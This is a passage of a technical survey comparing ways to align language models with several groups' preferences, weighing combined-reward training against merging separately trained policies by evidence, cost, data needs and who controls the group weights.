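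Shi and colleagues compared MODPO with merging on Alpaca-7B, using 10,000 pairs of responses with separate labels for the better and the safer answer. MODPO, averaged over three training runs, did slightly better than output mixing, which generally beat weight averaging. Shi and colleagues consider output mixing's slightly worse results acceptable because, unlike MODPO, it doesn't need retraining for every new weighting of the two objectives.

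Xu and colleagues report the opposite ranking for their own method, VC-Soup, which averages specialist models trained only on preference pairs where the values agree. On two public datasets, it had better Pareto fronts than MODPO and a policy trained on a weighted sum of DPO losses. But VC-Soup differs from these baselines in its training data as well as in when it combines the values, so a fairer test would give the combined-reward methods the same filtered pairs.

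### Merging at intervals during training

IterativeRS, a method from Ghari and colleagues, merges the policies every m steps. A developer can set m to 1, which gives combined-reward training, to the total number of steps T, which gives rewarded soups, or to any value in between.

Ghari and colleagues' bound on the final policy's shortfall has terms for infrequent merging, disagreement between objectives, and how far the reference policy starts from the best combined policy. They suggest that a moderate m may give the best trade-off, because a very large m also shrinks the disagreement term.

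Ghari and colleagues assume that no gradient is larger than G and that every loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ. Under these assumptions, the disagreement is at most G²/(2μ), and the saving from infrequent merging is always smaller than the penalty, which is proportional to (m − 1)²·G². The bound is therefore lowest at m = 1, so the theorem favors combined-reward training and cannot explain why an intermediate schedule would perform better. Ghari and colleagues do warn that a tighter bound need not mean better results in practice.

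In the experiments, the intermediate schedule did win on average reward. Each test had three equally weighted rewards:

- Summaries of Reddit posts by Llama-3.2-3B, with merges every 40 of 160 steps. The rewards were for faithfulness, summary quality and general quality, and the average score also includes ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.
- Small molecules, written as text by a version of GPT-2, with merges every 4 of 100 steps. The rewards were for three energy properties.
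- DNA sequences, with merges every 8 of 200 steps. The rewards were for activity in three kinds of cells.

Ghari and colleagues also computed a consistency score for each output by dividing its average reward by the standard deviation of its three rewards. A higher score means the three rewards are more even relative to their average. The table gives the average reward, with the consistency score in brackets.

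| Task | Combined rewards | IterativeRS | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.4525 (4.55) | 0.4849 (4.91) | 0.4732 (4.59) |
| Molecules | 1.291 (4.19) | 1.402 (3.59) | 1.306 (4.27) |
| DNA | 0.567 (3.14) | 0.593 (3.83) | 0.567 (3.82) |
| DNA, other training algorithm | 0.579 (3.59) | 0.583 (3.99) | 0.581 (5.72) |

The last row replaces PPO with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that does not need a network to predict rewards. With RLOO, the gaps in average reward almost disappear, and rewarded soups is by far the most consistent method. On molecules, IterativeRS is the least consistent of the three. Consistency may matter more than a small gain in average reward to a developer who cares about the worst-off group, but no method is the most consistent across the experiments.

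Several details of the experimental setup favor merging. On summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the best model for both merging methods, while combined-reward training had a single fixed setting. The merging methods also used about three times as much training, because they trained three policies for the full number of steps. The combined-reward baseline differs from the formula in the theorem, so it is not exactly the m = 1 end of the scale.

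For molecules and DNA, the averages cover only each model's Pareto-optimal outputs, meaning those that no other output of the same model beats on every reward. This suits drug discovery, where a chemist needs a few excellent candidates and can discard the rest, but it suits chatbots less well because their users also receive the bad answers.

### Comparisons from 2026

The comparison in *Evolutionary Soups* again uses Llama-2-7B. For combined-reward training, the researchers trained a separate model at each of 11 weight settings for two rewards and 21 settings for three. The results depended on the task:

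- Helpfulness against safety: rewarded soups and output mixing stayed on a single curve between the two specialists, and combined-reward training reached further.
- News summaries: most methods had nearly the same front.
- Harmlessness, helpfulness and humor: combined-reward training covered the widest range, although it broke down at the high-harmlessness end.

This agrees with Shi and colleagues' results on the assistant task. Both experiments used the same model and three objectives, so this is closer to a replication than to independent evidence.

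The researchers' own method also merges specialists. A small network chooses new interpolation weights at every layer, based on the model's internal state, so the blend can vary with the prompt. The method matched combined-reward training on helpfulness and safety, but not on the assistant task. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the frozen specialists, which limit what any blend of them can do. They also found that setting the interpolation weights equal to the group weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable score. Comparisons that set the weights this way, including that of Shi and colleagues, probably understate what weight averaging can do. Only rewarded soups and the new method had three training runs each, so the variation in the combined-reward results is unknown.

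*Swiss-Knife* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model during generation, includes a test on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that reverses the ranking of the two merging methods. Rewarded soups averaged 0.703 and output mixing 0.474 on a score built from a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any component is low. The untuned base model scored higher than both, at 0.750. The table shows the settings that put all the weight on one objective.

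| All the weight on | Weight averaging | Output mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Honesty | 0.720 | 0.458 |
| Harmlessness | 0.543 | 0.473 |

With all the weight on one objective, there is nothing to merge, so both methods should return that objective's specialist and get the same score, apart from chance. The gaps of 0.07 to 0.26 suggest that the two methods also differed in something else, perhaps the specialists or the decoding settings, so the test is weak evidence about which way of merging is better.

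*SMOPD* (2026) combines separate and joint training. The researchers train several teachers, each prioritizing one reward, and then train a single student to imitate them (distillation). Their baseline is a combined-reward method that puts each reward on a common scale before adding, which they argue still struggles when one reward is fine-grained, with scores from 0.1 to 1, and the other is only 0 or 1. The distilled student beat the baseline with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, both on rewards that complement each other and on helpfulness against harmlessness. This supports the argument of Liang and colleagues that rewards can interfere with each other during training. However, the student must be retrained for each new trade-off, so the method loses the main convenience of merging.

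### Merging models trained by reinforcement learning

Separate research merges models that are good at different tasks. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, tested whether the training method affects how well such models keep their abilities after merging. They trained Llama-3.1-8B specialists in math, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking. One set learned by imitating example answers, and the other learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They then merged the specialists in pairs and measured how much of its original score each one lost.

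| Merging method | Loss, supervised models | Loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight averaging | 22% | 17% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 8.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

Task arithmetic adds the specialists' parameter changes to the base model, scaled by a constant. TIES drops small changes and keeps the larger change when two specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions. DARE randomly drops some changes and scales up the rest.

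Reinforcement learning was ahead with every method, and its advantage held with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and two other base models. The advantage was smallest for plain weight averaging, which rewarded soups uses, mostly because the puzzle specialist lost 56% of its score. The other four specialists lost 2% to 6%.

Ren and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's better results partly to its smaller updates. On math, supervised training moved the parameters about eight times as far as reinforcement learning did. If the error from averaging grows with the square of the distance, it would be about 70 times larger for supervised training. Reinforcement learning scales each response's update by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. When nearly every response earns the full reward, the advantages approach zero and the parameters stop moving.

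This reasoning also applies to group policies, at least in theory. A policy trained with a KL penalty still produces responses with different rewards, but at its optimum the reward minus the penalty term, r − β · log(π/π_ref), is the same for every response. For group A in the running example, it is 2.25 for y1, y2 and y3, so the updates fade out there too. Ren and colleagues' second reason, that the training responses come from the model itself, doesn't hold for DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

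The experiment has an important confound. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on math, code and instruction data before reinforcement learning, and they describe this step only for the reinforcement learning models. The code specialist trained with reinforcement learning had therefore already been fine-tuned on math before it was merged with the math specialist. The fine-tuning data did not include puzzles, and the puzzle specialist lost the most.

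The best merging methods may also be unsuitable for group-specific policies. TIES resolves each conflict by discarding the smaller change. This makes sense when merging a math model with a code model, because they answer different prompts. But if two groups want different answers to the same prompt, TIES would follow one group on some parameters and the other group on the rest, regardless of the group weights. Plain averaging lets opposite changes cancel, as they should in theory. For example, if group B's rewards were exactly the negative of group A's, the equal-weight optimum would be the reference policy.

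Unlike Ren and colleagues, McClendon (2026) compared merged models with a single model trained on all tasks, in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. The benchmark, AppWorld, consists of tasks a person might do on a phone, carried out in simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on easy tasks, one on medium tasks and a joint model on both, then merged the specialists in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the share of completed tasks from 6.6% to between 12% and 16%, and none of the differences between the trained models was statistically significant.

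Scores ranged from 12% to 16% on 168 test tasks, a spread of about seven tasks, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The merged models scored lower than the unmerged ones on a finer measure that gives partial credit, though McClendon cautions against reading much into this.

The two specialists' parameter changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.10. Such changes interfere little with each other. They are probably more like the changes from training one model to be polite and another to be accurate than those from training models for two groups that want opposite things.

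*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) merged three specialists that write test programs for computer chips. The specialists differed only in the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. They had similar overall scores but succeeded on different chip designs. Averaging their parameters gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 85.8% for the best specialist, a gain of about four trials out of 415. Distillation, with a simulator choosing the best teacher for each training prompt, reached 88.0%. Choosing the best specialist for each design in hindsight would have reached 90.8%. The specialists were trained with the same reward and no KL penalty, so the setup has no equivalent of a disagreement between groups.

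### Groups, welfare targets and model size

Neither line of research has compared the two approaches using preferences from real groups. Srewa and colleagues used survey answers from real countries and demographic groups, but they compared only ways of combining rewards. Jang and colleagues had people judge merged policies, but the preferences came from GPT-4 and they never merged policies with opposing preferences. A researcher could train one policy per country on the survey data, merge the policies and compare the result with a policy trained on the countries' average reward. Because the survey answers are multiple-choice, the researcher could also compute the exact divergence from the reference policy.

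Tests of nonlinear welfare targets are almost as rare. Besides the MOPO experiments, the closest is a second score in *Evolutionary Soups*, which measures the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from its best attainable value. Of the methods that can change the weights without retraining, the one with layer-by-layer weights scored best in all three tasks. With equal weights, the score resembles the largest alignment gap without the KL penalty. A group version would need each group's best attainable reward, which a developer can estimate from that group's own policy.

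The models in these head-to-head tests with combined training are also small. The largest has 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than current flagship systems. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that plain weight averaging harms larger models less. After averaging, the reinforcement learning specialists for math, code and instruction following lost 7.6% of their scores on average at 3 billion parameters, 6.2% at 8 billion and 1.7% at 24 billion. The supervised specialists lost 18.2%, 12.4% and 5.6%. The 24-billion-parameter model comes from a different family than the other two, so size may not be the only cause. If the trend is real, tests on small models make weight averaging look worse than it would be at the scale where developers would use it.

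## Training cost, data needs and control over the group weights

Most of the measured differences in quality between the two methods are modest, so a developer may choose between them based on cost. The cost depends mainly on the number of groups, n, and the number of group weightings the developer wants to offer, k.

### Counting the training runs

Combined-reward training takes one run for each of k weightings, while merging takes one run for each of n groups. A developer who ships a single model with fixed weights (k = 1) trains less by combining the rewards first. Supporters of merging assume that k is much larger than n. Shi and colleagues argue that developers usually have fewer than five objectives, while users may want any number of weightings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes the same assumption and adds that combined-reward training also needs a separate copy of the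 model for each weighting.

Suppose there are four groups and the developer sets their weights in steps of one third, which gives 20 possible weightings. Combining the reward models before training takes one training run per weighting. Four of those runs put all the weight on one group, so they produce the four group policies. Merging trains only these four and computes the other 16 policies from them.

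| Four groups, 20 weightings | Combined-reward training | Weight averaging | Output mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training runs | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Models in memory, one weighting in use | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Models in memory, all 20 weightings in use | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Network passes per generated token | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Output mixing needs the most memory of the methods compared when everyone uses the same weighting, and the least when users with all 20 weightings are active at once.

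Steps of one third are coarse, but in steps of 0.1, four groups have 286 possible weightings and eight have 19,448. Rame and colleagues argue that a fine grid is necessary because small changes in preferences can change the best policy a lot. In the running example, which supports this argument, a developer who wants equal weights for A and B but has only trained policies at one third and two thirds loses at least 0.043 on the regularized objective, more than the 0.026 that training gains. If the nearest trained policy is 0.05 away in weight, the loss is about 0.005.

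A finer grid doesn't always help. In Tsoi and Dönmez's helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, using the nearest policy from a coarse grid missed the harmlessness score of direct training by 2.32 on average. A finer grid did best on helpfulness but missed the harmlessness score by 2.79, because the policy with the nearest weights often doesn't have the nearest scores. Averaging two neighboring policies came closer on harmlessness than choosing from either grid.

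### Memory and generation

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so output mixing with four full models needs about 56 gigabytes. Shi and colleagues reduce this by keeping one base model and a low-rank adapter for each policy, or they spread the models over several machines. A small adapter for a model like Llama-2-7B has about 4 million parameters, or 8 megabytes, so four of them add only about 32 megabytes.

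Adapters don't reduce computation, however, because each group policy still has to process every token. Each policy also keeps its own cache of intermediate results. For Llama-2-7B, each cache takes about 2 gigabytes in a 4,000-token conversation.

With four groups, output mixing saves 16 training runs but quadruples the compute needed for generation. It uses less compute overall only if generating all the output with one model would take less compute than 16/3, or about 5.3, training runs. A popular chatbot would probably exceed that limit, while an internal tool might never reach it. A developer can also use output mixing to find good group weights and then train one policy at those weights, for a total of five training runs.

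Published measurements disagree about whether combining reward models before training or merging policies afterwards takes less training time. *MOSLIM* (2025) lists 196 GPU hours for combined-reward training and 400 for rewarded soups, both with 7-billion-parameter models. These numbers would fit one combined-reward run (k = 1) and two specialist runs (n = 2). GPU-hour figures are hard to interpret without knowing k and n. *UC-MOA* (2025) reports that both methods take much longer to train than its own, which conditions a single model on the user's utility function.

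### One policy for all weightings

Combined-reward training doesn't always need k runs, because a developer can train one policy that reads the desired weights from the prompt. The Prompted-MORL baseline of Jang and colleagues did this for preferences written in words. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) does it with supervised fine-tuning alone. It scores example responses with every reward model, normalizes each reward to mean zero and standard deviation one, and trains the model to produce a response that matches the scores in the prompt. Each additional reward makes the prompt slightly longer.

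Few example responses score high on every reward, so the method has little data where it matters most. This problem is probably worse for groups with opposite tastes. Shi and colleagues also object that the method does not guarantee good behavior at weightings not used in training. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the usual objective averages over weightings, so a model can score well on it and still perform badly at a rare weighting.

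*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) keeps the n runs but trains each branch on a mixture of data that leans toward its own domain, so that the branches merge well later. For groups, A's policy might train on 75% of A's reward and 25% of B's, and B's policy on the reverse. Output mixing could still recover the policy for A's reward alone, with exponents of 1.5 and −0.5. Weight averaging would have to extrapolate beyond both policies, and it broke down when it did this in the test with negative weights. Adding a group would also change every mixture, so the developer would have to retrain all the policies.

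### When something changes

| Change | Combined-reward training | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| New group weights | One run per new weighting | No training |
| New group | One run per weighting that includes the group | One run |
| New welfare function of average rewards | One run | A new search for weights |
| New welfare function of single responses | One run | Not possible in general |
| New starting model | k runs | n runs |

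Adding a fifth group increases the number of weightings in a grid with steps of one third from 20 to 35. Combined-reward training then needs 15 more runs, while merging needs one. For merging, the new group policy must start from the same reference policy and use the same β as the others, or the developer has to correct the exponents. With either method, the developer also has to decide which existing groups lose weight.

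A search like MOPO's finds the weights for a new welfare function of average rewards without training, but it needs reward models to measure those averages. The last row matters for companies that often replace their starting model, because merging multiplies the work of every upgrade by n if they offer only one weighting.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, handle disputes about the welfare function with less computation by building a small portfolio of policies. For every power mean with p up to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best. In the running example, the max-min policy gives both groups about 1.21 after the KL penalty is subtracted from each group's reward. Every power mean of two equal numbers is that number, so the policy's welfare is 1.21 for every p. No policy can exceed 1.36, the best attainable average, because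 the power mean never decreases as p rises. The max-min policy therefore reaches at least 89% of the best welfare for every p up to 1. The equal-weight policy reaches only 68% when the rule is the minimum. These percentages depend on the groups' zero points.

### How much data each group needs

Every method needs comparisons from each group, including DPO, which doesn't need reward models. The lower bound of Park and colleagues shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so if one group supplies a tenth as many comparisons as another, its worst-case shortfall is about √10, or 3.2, times as large.

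A developer can give each model more data by putting similar people together. The clustering algorithm of Park and colleagues divides N people into K clusters, much like the one in MaxMin-RLHF, and fits one reward model per cluster. Leaving out constants and a small term, the average shortfall per person is at most about

[(log K + k_f·K·log(N_p/k_f))/N_p + k_f·log C/(N·N_p) + D²]^(1/4),

where N_p is the number of comparisons per person, k_f is the number of shared features and C measures how rich the class of possible features is. D is the average discrepancy between a person and their cluster. It measures how differently any one reward model in the class could fit that person's choices and the whole cluster's choices.

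Increasing the number of clusters, K, makes D smaller because each cluster's members are more alike, and this reduces the bias. But the first term grows because more models must be fit to the same data, which increases the variance. The best K balances the two and rises as people provide more comparisons.

The bound probably overstates how much extra clusters add to the shortfall, because its first term divides by the number of comparisons from one person, although each cluster model learns from all its members. Because of the fourth root, halving that term takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person, against four times for the bound on personal models. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to the need to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. A developer who already knows the groups doesn't have that problem.

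The other remedy is to learn a set of features shared by everyone, with a few personal weights for each person. Suppose the language model represents each response with d = 4,096 numbers and ten features are enough. For 100 people, separate linear reward models have 409,600 unknowns in total. The shared approach has 40,960 unknowns for the features and 1,000 for the personal weights, about a tenth as many.

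The saving is roughly N/k_f, so it disappears when there are few groups. With four groups whose rewards differ in four independent ways, the shared version has slightly more unknowns than the separate models. Sharing works better if the developer tracks individual annotators, since a group may contain hundreds of them. It also assumes that people's weights spread over all the features. A feature that matters only to a tiny minority violates this assumption, so sharing helps least with the tastes that pooling already hides.

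Shared features also make new groups easier to add. Park and colleagues prove that a new group can reuse the features, leaving only k_f weights to learn. However, no choice of weights will capture a preference for something that the earlier annotators never responded to.

One test of both remedies used comparisons of Reddit summaries from the five workers who had labeled the most pairs, with 5,373 pairs from each. Personal reward models and a version with two clusters both predicted choices better than a single pooled model. With LLaMA3 8B, the difference was statistically significant. Training only a final layer on a frozen language model worked less well than also training the model's last 30% of layers. Few annotators label thousands of pairs, so the test doesn't show how the remedies work with 50 comparisons per person.

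This data requirement applies to both orders. Park and colleagues' bounds contain the same term for a person's own data whether the developer trains personal policies or one policy on the combined reward. The orders can differ in privacy, however. Federated reward aggregation keeps comparisons local but exchanges responses and scores throughout training. Rame and colleagues note that their method needs no communication between servers during training, so each group could train on private data and share only the finished parameters.

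### Choosing the weights before or after training

Rame and colleagues borrow the term "semi-blind" for fixing the group weights before training. They would rather let the people affected choose among merged policies than leave the decision to engineers.

Conitzer and colleagues also object to hidden choices, but they propose writing an explicit social welfare function into the training pipeline. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and the function combines the jurors' rankings into one before the reward model learns from it. In another, the developer trains a model to predict each evaluator's ratings from facts about that person, and the function combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the people the system affects. The result then depends on the sample and the published function rather than on who signed up as an annotator.

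The choice of aggregation function can change the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. This is a reason to publish the rule and to fix it early, because an official who sees the results first can choose the rule that produces the outcome they prefer.

A single model also makes the developer easier to hold accountable. An auditor can test one policy thoroughly, but merging can produce a different policy for every weighting, and the developer can change the weights without a training run that would leave a record. But a developer can publish the weights of a merged model as easily as a formula for combining rewards, and can log every change. Who sets the weights therefore seems to matter more than when they are set. Merging doesn't make the choice more democratic if the developer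 keeps control of the weights. Combining rewards also adds no transparency if the developer keeps the formula secret.

### The capability tax

Gans (January 2026) argues on economic grounds in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that building one weighting into a model reduces its capability, a loss described as a "capability tax".

1. The starting model can give many responses to a prompt, and each response has a score on several criteria.
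2. The developer trains on one weighting of the criteria with a weak KL penalty, so the policy gives nearly all its probability to the best response for that weighting.
3. Some users have a different weighting, for which another response is best.
4. A system that learns the user's weighting first and then selects the best response does strictly better on average.

In the running example, if the developer puts a weight of 0.75 on A and uses a very weak penalty, the policy always answers y1. A user who puts 0.75 on B values y1 at 0.75 and y2 at 1.5, so this user gets half the possible value. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), the developer's weights give this user 0.99, compared with 1.26 from a policy trained for the user's own weighting and 1.17 from the untrained reference. Gans recommends a stronger penalty to developers who must build in a weighting. It reduces the tax here, but the user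 would still be better off with the untrained model.

The theorem compares training with an ideal selector that knows the user's weights and can search every response, so we should expect the selector to do better. The theorem also has little bearing on merging. At β = 1, exact output mixing produces the right policy for any weighting without loss. With a very weak penalty, A's policy always answers y1 and B's always answers y2. Merging them can't recover y3, the best response for anyone who gives A between a third and half of the weight. The argument therefore supports sampling from the starting model and choosing among the samples with reward models more than it supports merging group policies.

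Gans accepts that built-in preferences work better when the objective is stable, or when the system has no time to generate and compare many responses. People may also choose badly. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated AI probabilities and often overrode them with their own less accurate judgments. If setting group weights takes similar effort, many users will ignore the option, and a good default may serve them better.

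### Serving each group its own policy

A developer can also skip merging and give each group the policy trained on its own reward. This takes n training runs but only one network pass per token, and it needs little extra memory if the policies are stored as adapters. No one has to choose group weights. In the running example, A's average reward is 2.64, compared with 1.92 under the equal-weight policy, and B's is 1.58, compared with 0.85.

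These gains depend on identifying each user's group correctly. A member of A who gets B's policy by mistake averages only 0.76. For A's members, separate policies beat the equal-weight policy only if the system identifies them correctly at least 62% of the time. The threshold for B's members is 42%, because the equal-weight policy serves them poorly. Letting users choose their own policy avoids most of this problem.

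Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate systems to a party splitting up because it can't agree on a restaurant. The groups can already exist, as countries do, or the developer can form them from the feedback. They list drawbacks. Splitting may divide people unnecessarily. A national government that wants one system for all its citizens can't offer two without, in effect, splitting the country. Separate systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

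A small group's own policy is trained on little data. A developer could serve the group a blend that gives most of the weight to its own policy and some to the policies of similar groups. Like clustering, this adds some bias but reduces variance.

### What evidence would settle the choice

A company that ships one model to everyone should estimate how often it would change the group weights. If it would change them fewer than n times per starting model, combining rewards first takes fewer training runs. If it expects to change them often, it should compare the full cost of each method at its own traffic volume, including generation and testing every blend.

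Measuring the effect of scarce data requires a controlled experiment. Researchers could give one group 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons, hold the other groups' data fixed, and measure that group's shortfall under both methods. The bounds predict the same dependence on data for both, but they don't cover errors from training a policy for a long time on one poorly fitted reward model.

For products that let users set the weights, a company could randomly assign people to a default policy or an adjustable blend and ask them to rate the answers without knowing which they got. If most users leave the weights alone or choose blends they later rate lower, there is less reason to choose the weights after training. For separate policies, the important measurements are how accurately the system can tell the groups apart and how much people disagree within each group, since a group policy can't help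 members who disagree with the rest of their group.

Researchers could also test claims about accountability by hiding the same unfair treatment of one group in a single trained policy and in a family of merged ones, then comparing how often auditors with equal time find it.
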